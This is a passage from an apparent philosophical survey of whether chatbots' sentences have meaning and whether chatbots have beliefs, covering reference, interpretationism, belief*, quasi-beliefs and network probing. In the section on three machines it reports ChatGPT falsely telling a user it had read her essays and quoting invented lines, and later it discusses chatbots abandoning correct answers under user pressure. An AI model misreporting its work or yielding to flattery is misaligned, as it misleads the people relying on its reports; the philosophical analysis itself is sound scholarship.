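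1. At each point in a conversation, there is a ranking of the people and things under discussion by how prominent they are.
2. Each new expression changes the ranking according to conventions. Grammatical position, intonation and pointing gestures all have an effect, and so does the way one sentence connects with the next.
3. A pronoun refers to the highest-ranked item that fits it, so "she" refers to the highest-ranked female.

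They particularly emphasize the connections between sentences. After "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul", most people understand "He has family there" as an explanation of the trip. "He likes spinach" in its place baffles people because they look for an explanation and can't find one.

Such connections affect what pronouns refer to. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. If Liz poked someone as a result of the tickling, "him" refers to Phil. If the sentence describes two parallel actions, "him" refers to Stanley, who is in the same grammatical position in the first half.

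A follower of Grice could say that hearers are only working out what a sensible speaker would intend. Stone and Stojnić reply with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this sentence faulty. They take "her" to refer to Reagan, the object of the first half, and think the speaker has used the wrong pronoun. If they were only looking for a sensible intention, they would choose Thatcher, who is female and is the subject of the first half. They stick to the parallel reading even though it makes no sense, as people do with a rule of grammar but not with a clue about someone's intention.

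This is good evidence for a rule, but the example depends on pronunciation. Stone and Stojnić note that "her" can refer to Thatcher if it is given contrasting stress. Since a chatbot's written sentences usually don't indicate stress, the conventions determine less of their meaning than they do for speech.

The account has a more serious gap. The rules determine who "him" is once it is clear whether Liz's poke is a result of the tickling or parallel to it, but they don't determine which it is. Stone and Stojnić treat the sentence as ambiguous between two structures, each with a definite content. They want to avoid the natural answer that the speaker's intention decides between the structures. They could extend their account of words and say that the sentence has whichever structure the speaker, or the network, selected in producing it. Whether networks select structures in this sense is an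 empirical question. The sentences about the red glasses therefore remain a difficulty, though probably a smaller one than Hattiangadi and Schoubye think, because often only one reading would answer the user's question.

### Which Muhammad?

In their earlier book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed a purely causal account of reference. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it, a speaker keeps a mental file of information for each name, and the name refers to the dominant causal source of that information, even if the information is false. If most of what someone has filed under "Peano" comes ultimately from Peano's life and work, the name refers to Peano. Cappelen and Dever apply the same principle to machines, which can denote the dominant source of a set of information they received in training.

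Luke is an awkward case for this principle. He got the name "Peano" through a chain that leads back to Peano. But his file contains only the information that Peano proved a theorem in 1931, and that information arguably comes from Gödel, who actually proved it. The principle might then make Luke's "Peano" refer to Gödel, which is the result the story was supposed to rule out.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a different objection. Millions of people share the name Muhammad, but they say that a model has just one vector for it. If none of these people is the dominant source of the vector, the name refers to nobody. If a famous boxer is the dominant source, then when a model gives some other Muhammad his credit score, its words are about the boxer.

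But the name, like "bat", has a single vector only in the first layer. When the prompt contains a customer's bank records, the vectors for his name in later layers can carry information from those records, and the customer is the source of that information. Cappelen and Dever mention only information from the training stage, so they would have to extend their principle to what a system receives during a conversation. This extension seems natural, since people also rely on the conversation to tell one Muhammad from another.

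Hattiangadi and Schoubye also doubt that having a source is enough, because everything has causes and most effects don't represent their causes. This is a good objection if the proposal is meant to show that a vector *represents* someone. It has less force against the claim that a name in the output refers to someone. The name "Muhammad Ali" on an old poster refers to the boxer, even if nothing else on the poster represents him except perhaps a picture.

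### Using a name and founding one

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, distinguishes philosophers' theories of how mental states get their content from their theories of how words get theirs. He thinks that most people who ask whether language models' outputs mean anything test the models against theories of mental content, and he finds it implausible that models are sources of such content. But unlike the content of mental states, the meaning of words depends on a language that already exists, so a system without mental content might still use words meaningfully. Grindrod applies two theories of linguistic meaning and argues that models satisfy both.

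One of them comes from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished two roles in the practice of using a name. Producers are acquainted with the bearer and can add new information about it to the practice. Consumers pick the name up from others and rely on the producers, as Luke does. According to Grindrod, Evans's view implies that a model can use a name meaningfully but can't be a producer.

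The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, explains a word's meaning by its function and its function by its history, much as biologists explain what a heart is for. People have kept using the word "rain" because it has often enough helped them tell each other about rain. A heart that fails is still for pumping blood, and a word can similarly have its function even when the speaker has no suitable purpose. A model's word "rain" comes from the same line of uses, so it would have the same function.

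Millikan's theory makes it fairly clear why the outputs would have meaning without any new intention. It is less clear that Evans's producers must always be people. When he wrote, only people and perhaps some animals could keep track of an individual and report what it was doing. A chatbot connected to a camera could now do something similar for a fox that visits a garden every night, and pass on news about it under a name. Whether that makes the chatbot a producer depends on whether producers must *know* the name's bearer and, if they must, on whether chatbots know anything.

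### Copying and new sentences

Grindrod wants to show that models use words meaningfully in their own right. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend a more modest view they call bibliotechnism, on which models only pass on the meaning of what people wrote. They develop it from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries and printing presses. On this view, a model is a technology for passing on information, not an agent, and its output can have at most derived meaning.

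One example is a page of a biography that falls out of its binding, blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident. On this view, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare because it is causally connected in the right way with the word the biographer wrote, even though nobody intended anything by the copy.

A photocopy repeats a text, but language models often produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach this obvious problem by considering two much simpler programs.

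The first chooses single words at random from a corpus and copies them one after another. Each "Shakespeare" it copies refers to Shakespeare. Very occasionally it will also produce the string "Shakespeare was born in 1564". If each of the five words made up a thousandth of the corpus, the chance would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^5 = 10^{-15}$$

on any given attempt. Lederman and Mahowald judge that even then the string as a whole wouldn't mean that Shakespeare was born in 1564. Nothing about the sentences in the corpus explains why these words came out in this order, so the program has copied the words without the "glue" that holds a sentence together.

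The second program replaces each name in a sentence with another chosen at random. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, so it must mean something, although perhaps nobody has ever thought it. The words still combine into a sentence because the program preserves the original grammar.

Lederman and Mahowald say that a program of this kind is causally sensitive to a feature of its input. Their rough test is whether the program would reliably produce text with the feature if the input had it, and text without the feature if the input lacked it. For language models, they propose intelligibility as the feature. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's slightly modified version of their definition, an expression is intelligible in a language if someone could understand it in line with that language's conventions. Models trained on intelligible English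 produce intelligible English, but would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a dilemma. If "understand" means only that a reader can put some interpretation on the output, any marks are intelligible in some possible language, and the output has only ersatz meaning. If it means that the reader and the model arrive at the same interpretation, nothing a model produces is intelligible, because models don't interpret anything. They add that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns, since a model trained on the imaginary language English* would give the same outputs as one trained on English.

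These objections would apply to photocopiers too. A photocopier doesn't interpret the page, so it has no interpretation for a reader to share. And it would produce the same marks whether the page was in English or English*. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful, and presumably a copy of a page in English* would mean what the page meant in English*. So a device can pass on meaning without being sensitive to it.

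A photocopier does differ from a system that produces new sentences, because it preserves a particular text. A copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what she meant, but someone who copied it out carelessly might not preserve her meaning, and a new sentence has no original to preserve. The disagreement is therefore about whether ordinary words and grammar are enough to give a new sentence content. The sentence about Obama suggests they are, since it is hard to hear it as anything but false even though no one ever meant it.

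### Names that nobody has used before

Copying can't explain a name that isn't in the training data. Lederman and Mahowald raise this as a problem for the view they have just defended. In one of their examples, as Stone and Stojnić recount it, GPT-4 had to give a real historical figure a new name and state some facts about the person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre. In another task, a model named parts of a picture it had just produced.

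No earlier writer used these names for these things, so the names can't have inherited their reference. Lederman and Mahowald argue that repairing bibliotechnism would make it so complicated that there would be little reason left to hold it. They argue that the new names would be easy to explain if models had beliefs and intentions.

Stone and Stojnić think that intentions play no part in what the names refer to, and they give examples with human writers. Suppose a friend playing the same game writes a similar text about Marion Starlight, but has confused some French history and means Paul Barras. They maintain that the text is still about Robespierre. Or suppose the friend draws a rooster and a frog and writes, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but intended the names the other way round. They hold that Fred is still the frog.

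The drawing is convincing because "the croaker" fits only one thing in it. A reader who learns that the friend meant the opposite will say that the friend made a mistake, not that Fred is a cockerel. The public meaning of "croaker", which the sentence uses to introduce the name, is enough to explain this. The same explanation works for a chatbot.

The name "Marion Starlight" is a harder case. The friend's text, as quoted, mentions only a birth in the eighteenth century, a pamphlet, a leading role in the Revolution and an execution. Robespierre fits this description, but so, more or less, does his ally Saint-Just, who died on the same day. If the friend had one of them in mind, most people would say the text was about that man. Intentions therefore still seem to matter when the public facts fit several candidates. If so, a new name produced by a model with no intentions would sometimes refer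 to nothing definite, unless something inside the network favoured one of the candidates.

A model might also use a name consistently without introducing it. Suppose it writes a program that draws the frog, labels the relevant lines "Fred", and later responds to the request "Move Fred to the left" by moving the frog. The model's use of the name has connected it with the frog, though no sentence has done so. Neither copying nor a description explains this very well. It also doesn't fit the claim that models can't originate the use of a name, although a critic could say that the label referred to the frog only once the user started using it.

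### Words that don't stand for anything

Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied to Mandelkern and Linzen in a 2024 paper subtitled "an internalist rejoinder". Internalists hold that a word gets its meaning from inside an individual's mind, from features of the concept that the person associates with it. They could accept everything in the story about Luke and still deny that it explains much about meaning. A chain can lead from the name "Peano" back to Peano, but a chain for "and", "some" or "unless" has no object at its beginning.

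Many internalists would explain these words by their conceptual role, the pattern of inferences they take part in. Someone means *and* by "and" if, roughly, she is prepared to infer "It's cold and wet" from "It's cold" and "It's wet", and either of those from the longer sentence. Language models also follow this pattern. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that the same pattern describes an electronic switch that is on only when both its inputs are on, and nobody thinks the switch means *and*. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if the things it connects are already contents. They think this rules out language models, because a model's sentences don't express contents, but whether they do is the point in dispute. If the words "cold" and "wet" in a model's output have their public meaning, "and" connects two contents there too.

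Such words are also less of a problem for Stone and Stojnić than for Mandelkern and Linzen. In Stone and Stojnić's account, people hand down a word together with the conventions for using it, and those conventions needn't connect it with an object. More radical internalists wouldn't accept this answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute to Noam Chomsky the view that the meanings of a public language are only projections from the private languages of individual speakers. If that view is right, there may be no public meanings for a model to inherit. The Twin Earth thought experiment counts against it, since speakers on Earth and Twin Earth have the same things in their heads and yet refer to different liquids. A determined internalist will reply that reference and meaning are different.

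### The same dialogue from three machines

In June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. When she became suspicious, it produced the sentence "I am actually reading them—every word." It hadn't retrieved the essays, and it quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić discuss this exchange because their view allows the obvious criticism that the sentence was false.

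Whether ChatGPT *lied* is a separate question for Stone and Stojnić, because they hold that a sentence can have its ordinary meaning even if the system that produced it didn't assert or mean anything. They illustrate this with three imagined machines that produce the same conversation. In the first, countless human workers somehow write the replies very quickly. The second is a simple program that finds relevant passages and joins them with mechanical paraphrases. The third is a neural network like the one Guinzburg used.

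In their view, the sentences have the same meaning in all three cases, and the claim to have read the essays could be false in each. But the workers would be expressing thoughts, while the stitching program would have none to express. Someone who knew only what the words meant, and that they were false, couldn't tell whether the neural network is more like the workers or the program.

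## The view that thoughts are whatever best makes sense of behaviour

A longer conversation would help tell the three machines apart. If Guinzburg had gone on to ask which of two essays was sadder, the workers could have answered sensibly, while the stitching program would soon have produced nonsense. Interpretationists think that such patterns in what a system does and would do are more than evidence of thoughts. On their view, a system believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain if attributing that belief to it is part of the best way to make sense of its behaviour.

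### Working out beliefs, desires and meanings together

The view grew out of an exercise called radical interpretation. As Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Donald Davidson described the exercise in 1973, and David Lewis published his own version a year later. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to "solve for the rest": what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

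A speaker's meanings, beliefs and desires are unknowns that depend on one another. Suppose Karl looks out of the window and says "Es regnet." If we knew what the words meant, we could tell what he believed, and if we knew what he believed, we could guess what the words meant. His actions don't settle what he believes either. He may take an umbrella because he believes it's raining and wants to stay dry, or because he believes it's sunny and wants some shade.

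Davidson's interpreter starts with the principle of charity, assuming that Karl is mostly right about what is in plain view, that his beliefs mostly fit together, and that he tends to act in ways that would get him what he wants if those beliefs were true. If Karl says "Es regnet" when it's raining and hardly ever otherwise, "It's raining" is a good translation. The interpreter can then attribute to him the belief that it's raining, and the umbrella suggests that he wants to stay dry. Later evidence can overturn any of this. If Karl also says "Es regnet" next to a lawn sprinkler, the interpreter has to decide whether he has made a mistake or the words have a wider meaning.

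Charity allows for mistakes that the interpreter can explain. It makes more sense to suppose that the doctor with the stopped watch wrongly believed it was 4 pm than that he used "two hours" to mean one hour. But nobody can be wrong about nearly everything. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) quotes Davidson's view that belief is "in its nature veridical", because error is possible only against a background of success. If someone seemed to believe that rain is dry, rises from the ground and comes in boxes, we would conclude that he wasn't thinking about rain.

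Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence. The same is broadly true of Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Lewis's interpreter also knows what is going on inside the head of the person being interpreted, so on Lewis's version, facts about the inside of a chatbot's network could count for or against an interpretation of it.

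### Advice about Madrid

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is taking her father, who can't manage stairs, to Madrid, and asks which museum they should visit. The chatbot recommends the Prado, advises her to ask about lifts, and says it hopes they have a wonderful time. An interpreter can attribute different thoughts to the chatbot and see which ones help predict its replies. Suppose the conversation then continues as follows.

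| Attribution | What one would expect | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| It believes the Prado is in Madrid | It will send a visitor from Seville to Madrid to see it | It does |
| It wants the user to see the Prado | It will defend its choice when she says she prefers modern art | It switches to the Reina Sofía |
| It wants to suggest something that suits her | It will change its recommendation | It switches to the Reina Sofía |
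| It believes her father can't manage stairs | It will avoid restaurants in cellars | It suggests one at street level |
| It hopes they have a wonderful time | It will ask about the trip when she writes again a week later | It answers her question about laundry |

The second attribution fails, and the third does better. The last one isn't refuted, since a reserved friend might not ask about the trip either, but so far it hasn't helped predict anything.

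The belief attributed to the chatbot about the father needs a further test, because the chatbot might only have a habit of mentioning lifts once the word "stairs" has come up. Suppose the user writes that her father has cancelled and her sister, a marathon runner, is coming instead. The word "stairs" is still in the conversation, so a chatbot with only that habit should keep giving advice about lifts. If the advice stops and the chatbot starts to include cellar restaurants in its suggestions, the belief explains its replies better than the habit does.

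Someone who could do all the network's arithmetic would predict its replies much more precisely. But as Chalmers points out, an explanation based on that arithmetic may be too hard for people to follow and may miss generalisations. Lederman and Mahowald use a similar thought to distinguish people from apples, since beliefs and desires help to explain what people do but not what apples do. They group chatbots with people, partly because chatbots produce new names like "Marion Starlight".

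They don't claim to have shown that interpretationism is true, only that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that chatbots have beliefs. Suppose someone gives it a probability of 0.3. If it is true, the evidence raises the probability that chatbots have beliefs from 0.5 to 0.9. If it is false, that probability stays at 0.1. Overall it goes from

$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.22$$

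to

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

With these invented figures, the person should still think it more likely that chatbots have no beliefs.

### From answering questions to having beliefs

Cappelen and Dever reach a much stronger conclusion, and they do so without assuming that interpretationism is true. In outline, their argument is:

1. Chatbots understand and answer questions. If someone asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the capital of Spain, it tells them.
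2. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something believes it.
3. To answer a question is to perform an action, and anything that performs actions has intentions and goals.
4. So chatbots have knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They treat answers as strong evidence of knowledge, and actions as strong evidence of intentions, but don't offer steps 2 and 3 as definitions. *Going Whole Hog* also extends the argument to desires, plans and reasoning, and concludes that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), the easiest way to argue that language models have beliefs is to infer knowledge from their correct answers, and belief from knowledge.

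One could accept that Claude answered the question but deny that it knows the answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that it would then be mysterious how we ever find out what anyone knows. Teachers set tests because correct answers show knowledge. Cappelen and Dever add that if Claude didn't know the answer, its success would look like an unexplained fluke. This goes too far, since an almanac is also reliably right about capitals without knowing them, because people who knew them wrote it.

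The first step is the weakest, because "answer" has a thin sense and a full one. A railway station display answers the question of which platform a train leaves from, but nobody concludes that the display has intentions. Steps 2 and 3 are plausible only for answering in the full sense, which requires understanding a question and telling the questioner something. Anyone can observe that chatbots answer questions in the thin sense, but a sceptic doubts that they do so in the full sense.

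Cappelen and Dever defend the step by arguing that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, with a success rate they would put well above 99 per cent. People hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object. ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced canned replies by simple rules, fooled people briefly at most. People have spent far longer with today's chatbots and still say that the chatbots understand and answer questions.

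They also argue that people mean this literally. A man who says his refrigerator is angry with him will take it back if someone asks whether refrigerators can be angry. But if he says ChatGPT told him how to get from Heathrow to central London, and someone asks whether it really tells people things, he will stand by his remark and describe the directions.

Finally, they deny that we need a theory of understanding before we can say that a chatbot understands. Biologists could find frogs long before they knew what makes something a frog. Similarly, we can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, even though nobody has a complete theory of Mandarin.

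They are right that one can recognise things without a theory of them, but the other two arguments are weaker. A driver will also insist that her satnav really did tell her to turn left, so asking whether someone would take a remark back doesn't distinguish the thin sense from the full one. And a high success rate over all cases is little evidence of accuracy on unusual ones. Someone who judges 990 people and refrigerators correctly but is wrong about all ten chatbots she meets is still right 99 per cent of the time.

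Cappelen and Dever consider the related worry that we may be good at recognising people, but not minds in general. They answer that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. This shows that we attribute minds to things other than people, but not that we do so accurately. We also have reason to doubt our judgements about chatbots in particular, because developers train them to produce fluent, relevant conversation. Such conversation is a good sign that a stranger has a mind, but a chatbot might produce it without having one.

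An interpretationist doesn't have this last problem. If the behaviour holds up under every possible test, then on this view there is no further fact about whether the system has thoughts, so the behaviour can't be misleading.

### Belief at the surface

Schwitzgebel defends a related view in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. A superficialist thinks that whether someone believes something depends only on facts near the surface, not on how the brain or other machinery produces them. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, to think less of a friend's taste when he buys a pair, and so on. All these dispositions have exceptions. Someone with this belief might still keep quiet in front of a sensitive friend, or wear the dungarees to put off a suitor.

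Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes him talk to strangers at parties, but he is an extravert because of how he tends to act and feel, whatever his brain is like. Likewise, if an alien recoiled from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, refused to buy them except as a joke, and looked down on anyone who wore them, most of us would say, without asking what was in its head, that it found them hideous.

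Schwitzgebel argues that people can express beliefs on this view. Expressing a thought means producing words *because* of a mental state, and a disposition to say "Madrid" seems a poor explanation of saying it. But a glass breaks because it is fragile, even though fragility is a disposition to break. The belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain also includes many other dispositions, such as a disposition to look for the Spanish parliament there, so citing it tells us more than that the speaker was going to say "Madrid".

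Unlike Davidson and Dennett, Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences as part of the surface. A friend who says she likes your dungarees while inwardly shuddering doesn't fully believe what she says. A system with no experiences at all could therefore be at best an in-between case of a believer. Since he expects people to go on disagreeing about whether machines are conscious, he introduces the term "belief\*" for belief without the conscious part. A language model has the belief\* that *p* if, roughly,

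- it consistently answers that *p* when asked directly;
- it often says that *p*, or something consistent with it, when *p* is relevant to another question;
- it rarely denies *p* or claims not to know;
- it draws the obvious conclusions from *p* together with its other beliefs\*;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against *p* turns up.

He thinks that people will find such talk hard to avoid. Suppose a robot that assists nurses left some pills in a drawer yesterday, and someone has since moved them. It will be natural to say that the robot rolls to that drawer because it believes the pills are there. He predicts that people will forget the asterisk in time.

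In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that we can understand chatbots as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes that *p* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes *p*. The chatbot in the Madrid example quasi-believes that the user's father can't manage stairs. An interpretationist would accept the same condition as an account of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term.

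The prefix "quasi" leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a belief, and whether the system that has it is conscious. It doesn't mean "not really", so anyone who says that chatbots have *only* quasi-beliefs needs a further argument. A researcher who wants to know which operating system a chatbot takes itself to be writing code for can ignore both questions. But they matter to anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot's sentence expresses a thought, and showing that the chatbot has a quasi-belief doesn't answer them.

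### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass any test of conversation up to a certain length. Its programmers list every sensible conversation of that length. When a user types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints its next line. The machine behaves like an intelligent person, but it only looks up replies. Intuitively, it has no beliefs about the topics it discusses, and the programmers did all the thinking when they compiled the list.

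The machine is a counterexample to the claim that the right behaviour is always enough for belief. Some philosophers keep the claim and say that the machine does have beliefs. Schwitzgebel remarks that on purely behavioural views, even a lump of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted like someone who does. A better view is something like Lewis's version, on which the interpreter also knows how the behaviour comes about. She knows about the list, so she can explain each reply without attributing any beliefs to the machine, though she still has to attribute some to its programmers. But this version gives up the idea that only outward behaviour matters.

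Cappelen and Dever aren't committed to any such claim about what belief is. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude he is the murderer, and the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't undermine our evidence. They think the possibility of mindless machines that talk like us doesn't undermine our evidence that chatbots have minds, either. A sceptic would have to identify what such a machine lacks, argue that nothing can have a mind without it, and show that chatbots lack it too.

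For Block's machine, the last part is hard to show, because a chatbot can't be a list of conversations. Suppose only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation. Then there are 10¹⁰⁰ sensible conversations of 100 tokens, which is less than a page, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A chatbot must compute its replies in a way that needs less storage, which may or may not involve something like thinking. Interpretationists who look only at behaviour can't use this point in their defence, because it concerns how the behaviour is produced.

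### Attributions that come too cheaply

DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. For example, one can make sense of a thermostat by saying that it believes the room is at 60 degrees Fahrenheit and wants it to be at 70.

Chalmers accepts that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. He calls such states "generalized propositional attitudes" and stipulates that they don't require a mind. Quasi-beliefs are also meant to be easy to have, and a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has some. But an interpretationist about *belief* has to explain why the thermostat has no beliefs. Her best answer is that attributing beliefs to it achieves nothing, because the rule "the heating comes on below 70 degrees" already predicts everything it does. No rule that short predicts how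 a chatbot's advice will change when it is for a marathon runner instead of someone who can't climb stairs.

This view makes belief depend partly on how hard it is to explain a system in other ways. A being that could do all of a chatbot's arithmetic in its head would not need to attribute beliefs to it, but a being that knew enough neuroscience would not need to attribute them to people either. Lederman and Mahowald point out that having another explanation doesn't make the one based on beliefs useless.

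The standard could also be too low in another way. *Are language models rational?* distinguishes beliefs from states that merely carry information, and even from other representations, by the standards of correctness that apply to beliefs. An interpretationist can look for signs of such standards in behaviour. In one of Cappelen and Dever's examples, a chatbot attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell. When the user replies that Gareth Evans wrote it, the chatbot admits its mistake and changes its answer.

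This shows little by itself, because a system that gives in to everybody would do the same. The chatbot's behaviour would be better evidence of a belief if it also refused to accept that Kripke wrote the book. Stone and Stojnić cite research from 2024 in which users often talked chatbots out of correct answers, which suggests that chatbots at the time were often not this firm.

### Answers that change

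Interpreting a speaker charitably requires some consistency in what they say, since nobody can make sense of a speaker who asserts and denies everything in turn. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel found that ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs to waffles, and sometimes stated no preference. He also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and it was only sometimes right. One reply first gave iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

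He concluded that language models didn't in general meet his conditions for belief\*, although they did much better on common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. He gives no figures for how often each answer came up, and the makers of both models have long since replaced them. Goldstein and Levinstein, who concentrate on mental representations, don't think the data settle whether chatbots have stable dispositions to act.

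Many people have no settled view about waffles and would answer differently on different mornings, but the reply about cobalt contained the right atomic numbers and ended with the right element. An interpreter might reasonably attribute the belief that cobalt is number 27, and treat "iron" as something like a slip. Cappelen and Dever warn against inferring from poor performance that there is no mind. Children make things up and contradict themselves, but nobody doubts that they have beliefs.

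Chalmers would decide case by case whether a system has a belief. A system seems to have a true belief if it consistently gives the right answer, and a false belief if it consistently gives the same wrong answer. If its answer depends on the prompt, it has no stable belief, but perhaps something like what Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing.

A simple average can hide what kind of instability a system has. Imagine an experiment in which researchers put the question about waffles and eggs in ten different wordings, each in twenty new conversations. One chatbot chooses eggs half the time whatever the wording. Another always chooses eggs for five of the wordings and always waffles for the other five. Both choose eggs in 100 of the 200 conversations. If *p* is the probability of "eggs" for a given wording, the chance that two replies to that wording agree is

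$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is 0.5 for the first chatbot and 1 for the second. The first seems to have no view. The second's answers follow a stable pattern that depends on the wording, and an interpreter would want to know what the five wordings have in common. Kripke's Pierre reliably assents to "Londres est jolie" and rejects "London is pretty". He has beliefs about the city, but his answers depend on the wording because he doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same place.

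When a chatbot gives way under pressure, its behaviour is also hard to interpret. Suppose a user insists that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and the chatbot apologises and agrees. This counts against the belief\* that Madrid is the capital under Schwitzgebel's last condition, because insistence is hardly new evidence. But the chatbot might still believe that Madrid is the capital and want to please the user. To find out, the user could ask it to plan a visit to the Spanish parliament. If the plan takes her to Madrid, it makes more sense to attribute to the chatbot the old belief and a desire to please her than a change of mind.

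## The view that thoughts are inner states with their own content

Representationalists hold that a thought is an inner state with its own content, and that behaviour is evidence of thoughts because thoughts help to cause it. When the chatbot agrees that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, the user can only guess from its later replies whether it has changed its mind. Someone with access to the network could check whether it still contains a state that represents Madrid as the capital. Representationalists think this would show what the chatbot thinks, as well as how it produced the reply. On their view, Block's machine has no thoughts about Madrid, however well it talks, because it contains only a list and a way of finding the right place in it.

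### What makes a state a representation

Millière and Buckner observe that machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any pattern of activity that varies with some feature of the input. Philosophers usually require more than this before they call a pattern a representation.

To begin with, the state has to carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that philosophers define this in terms of probability. For Fred Dretske, a state *s* carries the information that *p* only if, in suitable background conditions,

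$$P(p \mid s) = 1$$

Others require only that the state raise the probability of *p*, so that $P(p \mid s) > P(p)$. Suppose a fire breaks out in a house on one night in a thousand, and when the smoke alarm sounds, the cause is a fire one time in five and toast the rest of the time. The alarm meets the weaker definition, because its sounding raises the probability of a fire from 0.001 to 0.2, but it does not meet Dretske's.

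The system also has to use the information. A mechanic might work out a car's speed from how the dashboard rattles, but nothing in the car depends on the rattling. The car does use the signal from its speed sensor, because the cruise control opens or closes the throttle in response to it.

Finally, the state must be capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a neural state that flies usually cause and bees occasionally cause. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies-or-bees, and it is correct even when the frog snaps at a bee. Most naturalistic theories avoid this result by appealing to the state's function. If frogs have the state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, its function is to respond to flies, and it is mistaken when a bee sets it off. This is the idea of function that Millikan applied to hearts and words.

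### Finding "singular" and "plural" in a network

Nobody can tell what a vector of several thousand numbers represents by looking at it. Millière and Buckner describe how to find out whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural.

1. Researchers collect the model's vectors for many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural. They train a probe, a small separate program, to tell from the vector alone which kind of sentence it came from. If the probe is also right about new sentences, the vectors carry the information.
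2. They change the part of the vector that the probe relies on and leave the rest as it was.
3. They let the network finish its calculation and check whether the verb has changed to match.
4. They look at sentences where the model gets the verb wrong, and check whether the probe reads the wrong number from the vector there.

The simplest kind of probe multiplies the vector **h** by a list of learned weights **w**, adds a constant *b*, and turns the result into a probability:

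$$P(\text{plural}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

One way to make the change in step 2 is to replace **h** with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{2(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

This moves the vector straight across the boundary between "singular" and "plural". If $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$ was 2, it becomes −2, and the probe's probability for "plural" falls from 0.88 to 0.12.

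Without the second and third steps, the probe's success wouldn't prove much. The model might not use the information. Or the probe might have learned which nouns are plural and computed the answer itself from traces of the words. For the models tested, the erasure experiment ruled out both possibilities, at least as full explanations, because erasing number information made verbs agree less well.

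The fourth step concerns error. Suppose the model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If the probe reads "plural", and changing the vector to "singular" also corrects the verb, then the model probably represented the subject as plural. If the probe already reads "singular", the mistake must have arisen later, much as a speaker with the right word in mind can still mispronounce it. Millière and Buckner propose this as a method, not a finding, and they call the evidence it would provide defeasible.

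Even this test assumes that the state's function is to track the number of the subject. If its function were to track the number of the nearest noun, "plural" would have been correct. Pretraining gives a good reason to accept the assumption, because a network predicts verbs better if it tracks their subjects. But the number of a subject is a fact about a sentence, and it is much less obvious that predicting text can make a state be about a city, as a thought about Madrid has to be.

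### Content from a history of training

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad illustrated the difficulty with someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a network trained on text faces the same difficulty with its vectors. They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding", such as connecting a representation with the senses, with other representations or with a body of knowledge, and conclude that the only one that matters here is whether a state refers to something in the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the kind of grounding that matters but thinks that the problem remains unsolved.

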